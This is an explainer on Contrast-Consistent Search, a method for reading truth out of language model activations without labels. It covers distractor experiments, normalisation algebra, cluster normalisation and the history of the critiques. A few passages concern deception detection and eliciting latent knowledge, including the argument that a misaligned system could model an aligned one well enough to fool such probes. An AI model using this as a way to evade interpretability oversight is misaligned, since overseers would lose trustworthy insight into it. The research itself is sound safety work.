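The dispute is about how the 20 probes sort statements, so comparing their answers can resolve it. A researcher would first orient each probe with a few labeled questions, then record its answers to many new ones. Two probes with error rates of 8 and 9 per cent would both be wrong on 0.7 per cent of questions if their mistakes were independent, but on close to 8 per cent if they detected the same feature.

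A majority vote would be another quick check. If twenty probes were each right 92 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would almost always be right. If the vote did not improve accuracy, the probes would mostly be making the same mistakes. A reader suggested combining the probes in a similar way, and Roger expected little improvement because logistic regression could already have found the best linear combination.

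The comparison also needs questions on which the possible features differ, such as common misconceptions, statements that a particular character would dispute, and topics missing from the training data. Part of the comparison could follow *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which compares truth directions by their cosine similarity and by how well a probe trained on one task works on another. CCS probes trained from different random starts could serve as a control, showing how much disagreement comes from training noise alone.

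If the 20 probes gave nearly the same answers even on these questions, Burns would be right to treat them as one feature, though that feature might be popular opinion. If some followed the truth and others followed popular opinion, Roger would be right that finding the model's beliefs takes more than running CCS, and the researcher would need other evidence to choose between the probes.

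## Adding misleading features to see what the method learns

The theorems about the CCS loss show that a probe for any yes-no property could have as low a loss as a probe for truth, but not that training would produce such a probe. A direct test is to add a distractor feature, a property unrelated to the correct answers, and see whether the method learns it.

### How to run the test

1. Choose a feature with two values, such as one of two words at the end of the prompt, and assign it at random. Each value should go to half the questions, and equally often to questions with each correct answer. A probe that follows the distractor will then be right only half the time.
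2. Train a supervised probe on the modified data and test it on new questions, to check that the activations still contain the answer in a readable form.
3. Train the unsupervised method from many random starts, on both the original and the modified data, and keep every result.
4. Score each probe twice, once against the correct answers and once against the distractor.

The combination of scores shows what happened.

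| Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on distractor | Supervised probe on truth | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About 50% | High | The method found truth despite the distractor |
| About 50% | High | High | The method learned the distractor |
| About 50% | About 50% | High | The method learned neither |
| About 50% | Any | About 50% | The change may have made truth unreadable, so the test is inconclusive |

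Many random starts are necessary because a method may learn the distractor in only some runs. If it does so in 5 per cent of runs, a test of ten runs will miss the problem about 60 per cent of the time, and a test of fifty about 8 per cent. Averages can also be misleading. If half the probes follow the distractor perfectly and half ignore it, their average accuracy on the distractor is 75 per cent, although each probe scores either 100 or about 50 per cent.

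### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran four tests of this kind, mainly on layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, with 50 random starts for each method.

The first test used film reviews from IMDb. The standard prompt contains a review and ends with a statement that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" after this statement for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, so both texts in a contrast pair ended in the same word.

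All the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50 per cent when the words were included. PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, fell into two groups, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy.

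The supervised probe still classified the reviews well, though it was tested only on its own training data. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, a smaller model, and kept 30 per cent of the data for testing. Its supervised probe reached 94 per cent accuracy on the modified reviews, while PCA reached 51 per cent and CCS 53 per cent. The sentiment was therefore still easy to detect with a probe trained on labels.

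The distractor did not always mislead the methods. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the correct choice than with the added word, so PCA and k-means found the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the added word. The distractor also had less effect with T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. With the ordinary T5 on DBpedia, the unsupervised methods stayed near chance, although the supervised probe solved the task. These exceptions fit Farquhar and colleagues' explanation for the main result, that the methods find whichever suitable feature is most prominent.

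### Why normalisation does not remove the added word

Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe can't reach a low loss by detecting "Banana" alone. It has to detect the XOR of the added word and the answer word, which normalisation doesn't remove.

To see why, let a be 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let d be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Their product a·d is one way to write the XOR.

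| Text ends in | Answer word a | Added word d | Product a·d |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Within each pair, the product is 1 for one text and −1 for the other, which is the pattern that CCS rewards. Its sign for the "positive" text also shows which word was added. The product averages zero over all the "positive" texts and over all the "negative" ones, so subtracting each group's average leaves it unchanged.

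Truth behaves in the same way. Let c be 1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one, so that a·c is 1 when the text gives the right answer. In a simplified model, each activation is a sum of four parts:

φ = a·u + d·v + (a·d)·w + (a·c)·t

Here u, v, w and t are perpendicular directions in the activation space. Normalisation removes a·u. Subtracting the "negative" text's activation from the "positive" one then cancels d·v, which is the same in both, and leaves

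φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = 2d·w + 2c·t

One term separates the reviews by added word and the other by sentiment. PCA picks whichever of w and t is longer, and a CCS probe can reach a low loss with either. Subtracting more averages over the whole dataset wouldn't help, because the truth term and the distractor term have the same form.

This explanation requires the model to have a direction w for such an arbitrary combination. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks tested several pairs of features, one of which paired the answer words "true" and "false" with "banana" and "shed". A linear probe could detect the XOR of that pair too.

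### A character's opinion

Real data rarely end in "Banana" or "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next tried a meaningful distractor. They introduced Alice, a character described as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they added a statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. They then added the question "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

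On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The CCS probes did not split into two groups as they had in the first test. The effect appeared at every layer tested, and a single statement of Alice's opinion was enough to produce it in Chinchilla and T5. T5-FLAN-XXL was again an exception, but it showed the same pattern when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

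Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that the probe may have nothing to do with opinions. The word "positive" or "negative" appears in Alice's opinion and again in the final answer, and a probe that detects whether the two words match would produce the same results. The experiment therefore shows that the methods missed the review's sentiment, but it doesn't show that they found what a simulated person believes.

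Word matching could also explain some of CCS's successes. Marks suggested that a probe might classify film reviews by combining features such as whether the review contains "great" and whether the answer is "positive". This would fail on a review that says the film "makes a great doorstop", an example from a comment below the post by Angsten and Hays (2023), *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*.

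The third DeepMind test avoided the repeated word by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose between two topics for a text from DBpedia. The prompt began with worked examples in which Alice chose correctly except when the text was about a company. It described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company" and would do so again. It ended with a new text and Alice choosing one of the two topics.

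Half of these new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which side of each probe meant "true". A probe that followed Alice would then be right about other topics and wrong about companies. The usual scoring rule, applied to the company texts alone, would have reversed the probe's answers and made it look accurate.

Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla followed Alice's opinion on companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still found the correct topic. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high throughout. On the ordinary T5, CCS probes were about 60 per cent accurate on other topics and much more accurate on companies, with or without the anti-capitalist examples. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these probes mostly detected whether the text was about a company, a distinction that was prominent in the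 data because half the texts were.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the Chinchilla result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate, and none came close to always choosing Alice's answer on the company texts. PCA was 100 per cent accurate on these texts, even though the same examples had reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 96 to 39 per cent. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this kind of result with their absurd prefix. Laurito and colleagues suspected that model size explained the difference from Chinchilla. If they are right, the problem could become worse as models improve, but a few models that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a trend.

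Both Alice prompts also leave some doubt about what should count as the truth. In the third test, the final sentence states which option Alice chose. Since Alice answers wrongly about companies in this prompt, the true version of that sentence gives the wrong topic. In the second test, everyone copies Alice, so the person who says "I think it is positive" presumably does too. In either test, a probe could follow Alice because it had correctly detected whether the last sentence was true. It would still fail someone who wanted to know the topic or the sentiment, but not because it ignored truth. The banana/shed test is more artificial but does not have this ambiguity.

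The DeepMind team also tested whether CCS would find the beliefs of an unseen character. They wrote statements that implied a political outlook associated with particular mistaken beliefs, and expected the probes' outputs to match those beliefs. Instead, many of the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. Most of the team still thought it 90 to 95 per cent likely that CCS could find other characters' beliefs, though they were less confident than before the experiment. The published tests provide only limited support for this, because the clearest result could be due to word matching and the other result did not appear in smaller models.

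### The wording of the prompt

In the fourth test, Farquhar and colleagues added no distractor and instead compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions.

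On Chinchilla, the default prompt gave lower accuracy than the other two, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on the instructions in the prompt. They also saw no principled way to choose the right prompt. Choosing the one with the highest accuracy would require already having the correct answers.

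However, different instructions might change what the model represents, and the method could be detecting that correctly each time. Comparing the method with a supervised probe can help separate these explanations. Laurito and colleagues did this on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, and got these accuracies (in per cent).

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
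|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The supervised probe did equally well with every prompt, so the correct answers were just as easy to extract with labels under the default prompt. The default prompt apparently made them less prominent, which affects only the unsupervised methods. On TruthfulQA itself, Laurito and colleagues found too much variation between probes to draw a conclusion, and they considered many of the dataset's questions ambiguous.

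### More ordinary sources of error

The added distractors were deliberately strong, so these failures do not show how often a method will fail on ordinary data. But ordinary data can also contain prominent patterns that nobody has noticed, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why". Three earlier experiments on CCS used more natural changes.

#### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on LLaMA 30b's activations for plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The statements were about science and companies, and about half in each group were true. The table shows results for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, which can draw curved boundaries.

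| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, no negation | Average output, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At the first two layers, the probe rated almost every plain statement as true and almost every negated one as false. It had learned to detect negation, which normalisation was meant to hide. At the third layer, it reached a low loss in some other way but was no more accurate.

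This failure has a different cause from the banana/shed result. After normalisation, the two groups have the same average activation, so a linear probe gives them the same average score before the sigmoid. The probe could separate nearly all the plain statements from the negated ones only if a few extreme scores balanced the rest. A probe with a hidden layer has no such restriction and can use other differences between the groups, such as the shape of their distributions. Levinstein and Herrmann tried various methods and settings and reported similar outcomes, but their published figures do not show how a linear probe would behave.

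The experiment also lacks a good supervised control. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes with labels on plain statements, including the original versions of the negated scientific facts, and on negated statements about companies. These probes were only 53 to 60 per cent accurate on the negated scientific facts, so truth may have been hard to read from those statements even with labels. The results clearly show that CCS can reach a low loss with near-chance accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that it missed something a better method would have found.

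#### Words after the answer

Unlike the banana/shed test, Roger's test of added words, described earlier, gave every text the same ending. A constant ending can't separate one question from another, so a probe can't learn it as a distractor. The test checks whether truth stays prominent when the text continues. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that adding a full stop after the answer did not lower the accuracy of CCS on GPT-J's last layer the way adding "That's right!" did.

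Roger tentatively suggested that GPT-J's last layer mainly contains information used to predict the next token. When the text ends with the answer, that information is closely related to whether the answer was right. After a few more words it may not be, and information about whether the answer was right may be easier to find in the middle layers. This fits the better results eight layers earlier, but it does not explain why a supervised probe still worked on the last layer. The last layer evidently still contained the information in some form, so it seems more likely that the information became less prominent than that it was lost.

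#### Unequal numbers of "yes" and "no"

Angsten and Hays tested CCS by removing examples from two of the original datasets, rather than adding text, so that one answer was correct more often than the other. As the first section explained, normalisation then subtracts some of the difference between true and false along with the effect of the answer word.

A simple model shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose the truth direction assigns 1 to every true text and −1 to every false text, and "yes" is correct for a fraction f of the questions. The average is 2f − 1 for the "Yes" texts and 1 − 2f for the "No" texts. After these averages are subtracted, the "Yes" value minus the "No" value is 4 − 4f when "yes" is correct and −4f when "no" is correct. The probe answers "yes" when this difference is above zero. The last two columns of the table give the variance of these differences and the probe's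 accuracy when other influences add random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| "Yes" correct | Difference when "yes" is correct | Difference when "no" is correct | Variance due to truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 | 98% |
| 70% | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.36 | 92% |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 | 69% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 | 50% |

The more common answer moves towards the boundary, so most of the errors fall on questions where that answer is correct. When "yes" is correct for 90 per cent of the questions, always answering "yes" would be more accurate than the probe, even though the probe uses exactly the right direction. The variance due to truth also falls to about a third of its original value, which makes it easier for another feature to become the most prominent.

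Angsten and Hays found that the accuracy of CCS fell as the imbalance grew on both IMDb and RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The drop was smaller on RTE, and CCS was sometimes surprisingly robust. On IMDb, AUROC also fell. Shifting every difference by the same amount would leave the ranking of the questions, and therefore the AUROC, roughly unchanged, so training had probably also found a worse direction.

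In some of the intended uses of CCS, "yes" and "no" answers wouldn't be equally common. Angsten and Hays gave the example of asking whether each of an AI system's plans would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should almost always be "no". To balance such a dataset, a researcher would already need to know many of the answers. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues examined similar problems in stress tests of newer methods.

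### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to remove distractors without knowing in advance what they are. Their method, cluster normalisation, starts by averaging the two activations in each contrast pair. It groups pairs with similar averages using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the researcher to choose the number of clusters. It then normalises the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts separately within each cluster. Finally, the researcher trains CCS or PCA as usual on all the normalised pairs.

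The simplified model for banana/shed shows why this can work. Averaging the two texts in a pair cancels every part that contains a, because a is 1 in one text and −1 in the other. This leaves only d·v, the part for the added word, so the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". Inside the "Banana" cluster, d is always 1, so the average over the "positive" texts is u + v + w. Subtracting it removes w, the direction that had misled the probe, but leaves the part for truth.

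Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes for each condition. They clustered only the training data and tested the probes with ordinary normalisation, since new questions might not belong to any of the training clusters. The table gives accuracy on Mistral-7B in per cent.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 53 | 56 |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
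| PCA, ordinary normalisation | 51 | 68 |
| PCA, cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Supervised probe | 94 | 85 |

The repair recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the random words, measured against the supervised probe. It also helped CCS with Alice's opinion but made almost no difference to PCA. Results on five other models were usually similar, although the repair made the probes worse on Phi-2 in the opinion test.

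The ordinary CCS result for Alice's opinion also shows why researchers should score probes against the distractor as well as the truth. Laurito and colleagues report that only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion, and most of the others learned neither the opinion nor the sentiment. Without the score against Alice's opinion, the accuracy of 56 per cent would suggest that she had misled the probes.

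Cluster normalisation did not reduce the sensitivity to prompt wording. On CommonClaim, PCA had the same accuracies with and without it, and those of CCS changed by at most one point. The CommonClaim prompts contained no extra feature that varied between questions, so the clusters had nothing to separate. Laurito and colleagues also acknowledged that their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

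The method relies on the average of each pair containing no information about the correct answer, an assumption that Laurito and colleagues thought held in practice but needed more study. It could fail on film reviews. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so the model may represent the review's sentiment in both, and averaging would not cancel it. If the clusters separated favourable from unfavourable reviews, "positive" would be the correct answer for every pair in one cluster and "negative" for every pair in the other. Normalising each cluster would then remove the difference between true and false, as it does in a dataset where every answer is "yes". The accuracies of 77 and 81 per cent show that this did not happen completely with the random words. A researcher could check a new dataset by comparing the clusters with the correct answers, but this again requires some labels.

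## Why the checks came when they did and whether they were adopted

Almost none of these tests depended on anything invented after CCS, so researchers could have run most of them in the week the paper appeared. The results came out over the following year.

Burns and colleagues posted the paper on 7 December 2022. By the end of the month, the early reader mentioned above had objected to its accuracy, its zero-shot baseline and its normalisation. Roger reported the tests with random and perpendicular probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, posted on 13 March 2023, 96 days after the paper. Emmons drew attention to the PCA results in May, Levinstein and Herrmann published their test on negated statements in July, and Angsten and Hays posted theirs on unequal answers on 5 August. The DeepMind team released its theorems and the banana/shed experiment in mid-December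 2023, just over a year after the paper.

### What people thought the paper had found

The early reader published a favorable summary first and saved the objections for a second post. In the summary, the reader wrote that a solution to ELK would far exceed everything AI safety had achieved so far, and that CCS was the right kind of method for one, although its accuracy was too low. The reader would have found CCS just as interesting if it had not improved accuracy at all. Someone who takes that view has little reason to ask for better baselines, because their interest in the method does not depend on its accuracy.

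Others were soon planning extensions. Later posts that link to Burns's companion post include one on possible ways to expand the paper (25 January 2023) and one on finding a model's concepts "by their shape" (23 February). The machine learning conference ICLR also accepted the paper by Burns and colleagues as a poster for its 2023 meeting.

The DeepMind researchers who criticized CCS had started out enthusiastic about it. They especially liked that it needed no labels, and they spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector that would compare the knowledge encoded in a model with the claims in its output. When they published their criticism, a curator at LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, chose their post for its list of recommended reading. The curator recalled that people had frequently called CCS one of the biggest recent advances in using existing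 machine learning methods to align models, and knew of dozens who had wanted to start research in this direction. This is one person's recollection, but it gives an idea of how much work the early checks might have redirected.

Some of the enthusiasm rested on a stronger claim than the paper had made. In April 2024, Filan opened his podcast interview with Varma by recalling an announcement that a fairly simple method could "extract the true beliefs of a language model on any given topic". He then asked whether the discovery was as good as claimed, but the quoted description probably reflects what many people had taken from the paper. It goes well beyond the paper's result, which was 71 per cent accuracy on standard yes-no questions.

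### What each check would have cost

The table lists the main checks, starting with those that needed the least new work.

| Check | Published | Work needed in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare CCS with PCA | May 2023 | None, since the paper contained the numbers |
| Work out the loss for an arbitrary yes-no property | December 2023 | A few lines of algebra |
| Score random probes | March 2023 | Applying untrained weights to stored activations |
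| Measure the loss on new questions | March 2023 | Applying trained probes to stored activations |
| Make one answer more common | August 2023 | Dropping some examples and retraining the probe |
| Add random words | December 2023 | Running the model on edited prompts and training new probes |
| Test negated statements | July 2023 | Writing new statements and running the model on them |
| Use a model known to answer falsely | December 2023 | Training such a model |

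Only the last of these was a substantial project. Even adding random words, which requires new activations, was cheap. One of the original datasets with one prompt wording has 1,000 questions, or 2,000 texts. GPT-J has about six billion parameters and performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a film review has 300 tokens, the total is

2,000 × 300 × 2 × 6 billion ≈ 7 × 10¹⁵ operations

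A data-centre graphics processor of 2022 could do this in a few minutes. Training a linear probe from 50 random starts adds little.

The effort each check required therefore explains very little about the order in which the checks appeared. The algebra needed no computer, but it didn't come out until December. The comparison with PCA required only reading a table, but more than five months passed before someone made its implications widely known.

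Burns had tried random directions in one narrow setting before Roger's post. The directions had near-chance accuracy, which may have made a fuller comparison seem unnecessary.

### Earlier sanity checks

Researchers had already learned similar lessons with other interpretability methods. Saliency maps are images that highlight the pixels thought to matter most to an image classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether these maps changed when the classifier's trained weights were replaced with random ones and, separately, when the classifier was trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays much the same in these tests can't be explaining what the classifier has learned, and some popular methods produced such maps.

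*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a comparable check for probes. Hewitt and Liang assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict it from a language model's activations. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. They subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on a real one, such as identifying parts of speech, and called the difference selectivity. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have succeeded by memorising.

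Neither test transfers to CCS without changes. The nearest equivalent of the first would be to run CCS on the activations of a language model with random weights. If it still classified film reviews well, the success would have little to do with what the model had learned about truth. Roger's baseline instead randomises the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. The second test resembles the DeepMind team's banana/shed experiment, in which each question also receives a random label. But Hewitt and Liang trained their probes to predict the random label, while in the DeepMind experiment the CCS probe could end up tracking either the random label or the right answer.

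Anyone working on probes in 2022 could nevertheless have used the general idea of replacing something meaningful with something random and checking whether the method still appeared to succeed.

### Why nobody ran them sooner

One well-supported explanation is that the principle behind the loss was so appealing that people did not look for another reason why CCS worked. Emmons reported hearing repeatedly from other researchers that CCS worked because of logical consistency, and almost never hearing about the contrast pairs. A LessWrong reviewer wrote in January 2025 that the loss function "had some mystique", and that most of the reviewer's hope had rested on building properties of truth into it. In a discussion of why the paper had spread so widely, one participant suggested that people wanted the idea to work because it expressed truth in mathematics. The participant also attributed the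 spread to the paper coming out soon after the ELK report and to interpretability being a leading direction in alignment research at the time.

Academic incentives may also have drawn attention to the loss. Emmons thought that machine learning researchers undervalue contributions like contrast pairs compared with new loss functions, although such details often determine whether a method works.

Faulty code is a weaker explanation. Roger warned in a footnote that both public releases of the CCS code contained major bugs. According to an unsigned list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, the GitHub version had a wrongly indented line in its training loop, since fixed, and its linear probe lacked a sigmoid. Without the sigmoid, the loss heavily penalises a probe for clearly separating the two texts in a contrast pair. Suppose the probe's raw scores for a pair are 5 and −4. With the sigmoid,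 these become probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.02, and the total loss is about 0.0005. Without it, the scores still add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero, but the confidence loss is (−4)² = 16.

That bug was in the GitHub version. Roger describes the other release, a zip file, as the code that Burns and Ye used for their experiments. The problems listed for the zip file are less serious. For GPT-J, its code added a space and an end-of-text marker where it should have added nothing, and the command in the instructions did not work. Two other listed problems are that the code normalised the data before splitting it into training and test questions, and that it scaled the activations differently from the paper's description. The later version of the paper describes scaling by a single number, which is closer to the scaling reported in the list.

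These problems probably wasted the time of people who tried to reproduce CCS, and may have led some to blame themselves for poor results. But they can't explain most of the delay, because Roger had a working version within about three months, and neither the algebra nor the comparison with PCA required any code. One of the listed oddities was that the random starting weights included the bias. This can't have distorted Roger's baseline, because the bias cancels when CCS compares the scores of the two texts.

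Burns had blamed some of the gaps in the evidence on a lack of good test settings. That explains why nobody could check whether CCS detected deception, but not why the checks with random probes and distractors were missing, since those can be run on ordinary film reviews.

Critics of CCS did quite well on the forum, although low rewards for negative results are another common explanation for the timing of such checks. Roger's post had 164 points from readers' votes by the time Burns's companion post listed it among its links, compared with 47 and 51 for the two posts on extending CCS. The DeepMind team's post reached 149. The exception was the post by Angsten and Hays, which had only 6 points although it tested an assumption that matters in practice. Formal publication was slower and more modest. *Philosophical Studies* published Levinstein and Herrmann's paper in 2024, and Bashkansky and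 colleagues presented their early-exit baselines at a workshop. These examples leave out anyone who tried CCS in early 2023, got poor results and moved on without writing them up.

The critics' practical aims may also help explain when the checks came. The DeepMind team examined the foundations of CCS after trying to build something with it, and Roger chose GPT-J because it was closest to the models that mattered for the intended use. Readers who only wanted to understand the paper could accept its explanation, but people who needed the method to work had to find out why it didn't. That takes months, even when each check takes an afternoon.

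### Was a year slow?

CCS was checked quickly by the standards of the field. Within 54 weeks, researchers had compared it with random probes and simpler methods, and had tested it on negated statements, unbalanced data and deliberate distractors. Guided backpropagation, a saliency method introduced in 2014, had been around for about four years before it did badly in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

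Burns and colleagues also made the criticism easier. They published the PCA results that Emmons later used against their explanation, and Emmons thanked Burns for comments on the post. Roger thanked Burns and Ye for answering many questions. The conference version already had a corrected description of the histogram by the time Burns replied to Roger's post, but Burns and colleagues did not revise the preprint, first posted in December 2022, until 2 March 2024.

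Two later reviews on LessWrong show how opinion settled. The forum holds an annual review in which readers reconsider posts at least a year old. Chan reviewed the paper and Burns's companion post together in January 2024, after about eight hours of work. Chan had expected CCS to fail, and gave Burns credit for trying a simple experiment when others doubted it was worth doing. Chan also credited the paper with bringing unsupervised knowledge discovery to a wider audience. However, Chan no longer considered the original form of CCS particularly promising, but still encouraged work in the area.

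A reader who replied to Chan thought that many people had dramatically overrated the results, partly because they misunderstood what Burns and colleagues had done and why it worked. The same reader thought highly of the ideas in the companion post, and believed those ideas had received far more attention because of the misunderstanding. Another participant agreed that the results were overrated, but no more so than other work that had spread quickly in the same community.

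The reviewer of Emmons's post, writing in January 2025, gave the CCS paper less credit than Chan did, and named the post as the main reason for losing enthusiasm about CCS. They wrote that a "lazy version" of the hope that networks represent human concepts in a simple way had fallen out of favor, though nobody had definitively refuted the idea. They were also somewhat confused about how similar PCA is to the CCS loss, and wondered whether the loss might matter more for other features. Schouten and Bloem's experiments later that year suggest that this was a good question, because PCA failed at the full stop and CCS did not.

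### Which checks became routine

The first follow-up work adopted the criticism unevenly. Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why CCS did poorly on models that generate text one token at a time, and EleutherAI warned that results could vary greatly between runs, datasets and models. In November 2023, six months after Emmons had argued that the loss contributed little, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* proposed a new loss. This was reasonable because the new loss improved accuracy, but it changed the part of CCS that Emmons considered least important. In 2024, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues made the fullest use of the DeepMind tests by repeating three of them on smaller models to evaluate cluster normalisation.

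Three works from 2025 and 2026 give a rough indication of more recent practice. They are a convenience sample, chosen because each one trains CCS or distributes code for it, so their authors had good reason to know the criticisms. Probing papers unrelated to CCS may well include fewer of these checks.

Two of the three papers used data in which another feature competed with truth. Canavan and colleagues built such datasets deliberately, and Schouten and Bloem varied truth and negation together. Schouten and Bloem also reported 30 random starts and a comparison with PCA. Three years after the original CCS paper, they still described the method's two-part objective as "only partially understood".

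The third work, *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), describes a software library that trains CCS and a related method, tests the probes on new questions and automatically adds a supervised probe for comparison. The library therefore includes two of the practices the critics recommended. It also uses Platt scaling to try to determine which side of the probe means "true". Platt scaling adjusts a probe's output by a scale and offset that are normally fitted to labeled examples. The description mentions neither a random-probe baseline nor a distractor test, although Roger co-wrote it and it cites the DeepMind paper when discussing the challenges that unsupervised probes face.

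The timing may be part of the reason. The team submitted the library to its journal on 9 December 2023, days before the DeepMind paper came out, and the journal published it in October 2025. But random probes had already been a known baseline for nine months at submission. A researcher who runs the package's standard command gets a supervised ceiling by default but has to add the random-probe baseline separately.

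Canavan and colleagues adapted the idea of a random baseline to prompting, but still chose each unsupervised probe's orientation with the test labels. In January 2024, Chan had asked someone to measure how much accuracy CCS would lose if researchers chose the orientation on the training questions instead, a check that needs no new activations or probes.

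## Deciding whether to drop the method, the family or the goal

By the end of December 2023, most of the criticism of CCS was public, and anyone working on the method had to decide what to do next. It is only fair to judge their decisions by the evidence available at the time, not by results that came out years later.

"Giving up on CCS" could mean three things. Researchers could drop CCS itself, with its particular loss and probe. They could drop the whole family of consistency-based methods, which turn a property that knowledge should have into a formula and search the activations for a feature that fits. Or they could drop the goal of finding a model's knowledge without labels. The table shows how much each piece of evidence counts against the method, the family and the goal.

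| Evidence at the end of 2023 | Against CCS | Against the family | Against the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and k-means do about as well | Strong | Weak, since it concerns one loss | None |
| Any yes-no property can have a low CCS loss | Strong | Weak, since other rules might exclude more properties | None |
| Probes learn added words or a stated opinion | Strong | Moderate, since PCA and k-means failed too | Weak |
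| Models may represent many agents' beliefs | Strong, if true | Strong, if true | Moderate, since a method might use something besides consistency |

Most of the experiments tested CCS and its close relatives. The case against the wider family of methods depended largely on an argument about what capable models represent, and nobody had tested that argument well.

### How likely the critics thought success was

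Five members of the DeepMind team were more than 95 per cent confident that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy, and 70 per cent confident that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not. They gave no figure for the goal, but they rated a full solution to ELK between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", and partial solutions as hard but possible.

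On these figures, CCS has a less than 5 per cent chance of helping directly, and the family has a chance of about 30 per cent. A reader who remembered only the first figure could have abandoned the whole family, which its critics thought much more likely to help. Neither figure includes indirect benefits, such as the use of contrast pairs to study other features.

The team said it had basically returned to its earlier views about ELK. This is a reasonable response when an apparent success turns out to have another explanation. Suppose someone had given the family a 30 per cent chance of working before CCS and 50 per cent after reading the paper. Learning that the loss contributed little to the result would take them back to about 30. They would need a separate reason to expect failure to go much lower.

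Someone could accept both the DeepMind team's estimate and Burns's, which sounds far more optimistic. In a discussion below the companion post, Burns put the chance that future models will represent truth in a usable way at about 75 to 80 per cent, mostly because developers might be able to prompt or train them to do so. But even if a model represents truth, consistency-based methods might not be able to pick it out. If the chance of representation is 77 per cent and the chance of then finding the right feature is 40 per cent, the chance of both is about 31 per cent.

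### Other agents have consistent beliefs too

The team was also pessimistic because it expected a capable model to represent the beliefs of other agents as well as its own. A model that predicts internet text does better if it can tell what the writer believes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that such a model would benefit from representing beliefs associated with different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people.

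An astrologer who thinks that Mars affects people's tempers also thinks that the opposite claim is false, so the probabilities they assign to the two claims sum to one. Many astrologers would also accept what follows from their belief about Mars, so stricter rules of logic would not exclude them.

Burns had hoped to separate a model's own view from human opinion by asking questions that no human can answer. The DeepMind team pointed out that the simulated agents need not be human. A misaligned superhuman system would probably have a very good model of an aligned one, and that simulated system could answer such questions just as confidently as the misaligned system itself. Burns's idea for detecting a simulated liar would not help detect a simulated agent that is sincerely mistaken.

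This matters even to someone who only wants true predictions and does not care whose beliefs they reflect. Two simulated agents may agree on every question people can check but disagree on an important one that people can't check.

#### How many candidates there might be

Burns expected only a handful of truth-like features. A reader of the companion post responded with an example that has many more. In it, a model stores each fact along its own axis, with a statement at 1 and its negation at −1. A probe that gives each axis a weight of 1 or −1 separates every statement from its negation, whichever signs it uses. With d facts there are 2ᵈ such probes, and only one labels every statement correctly.

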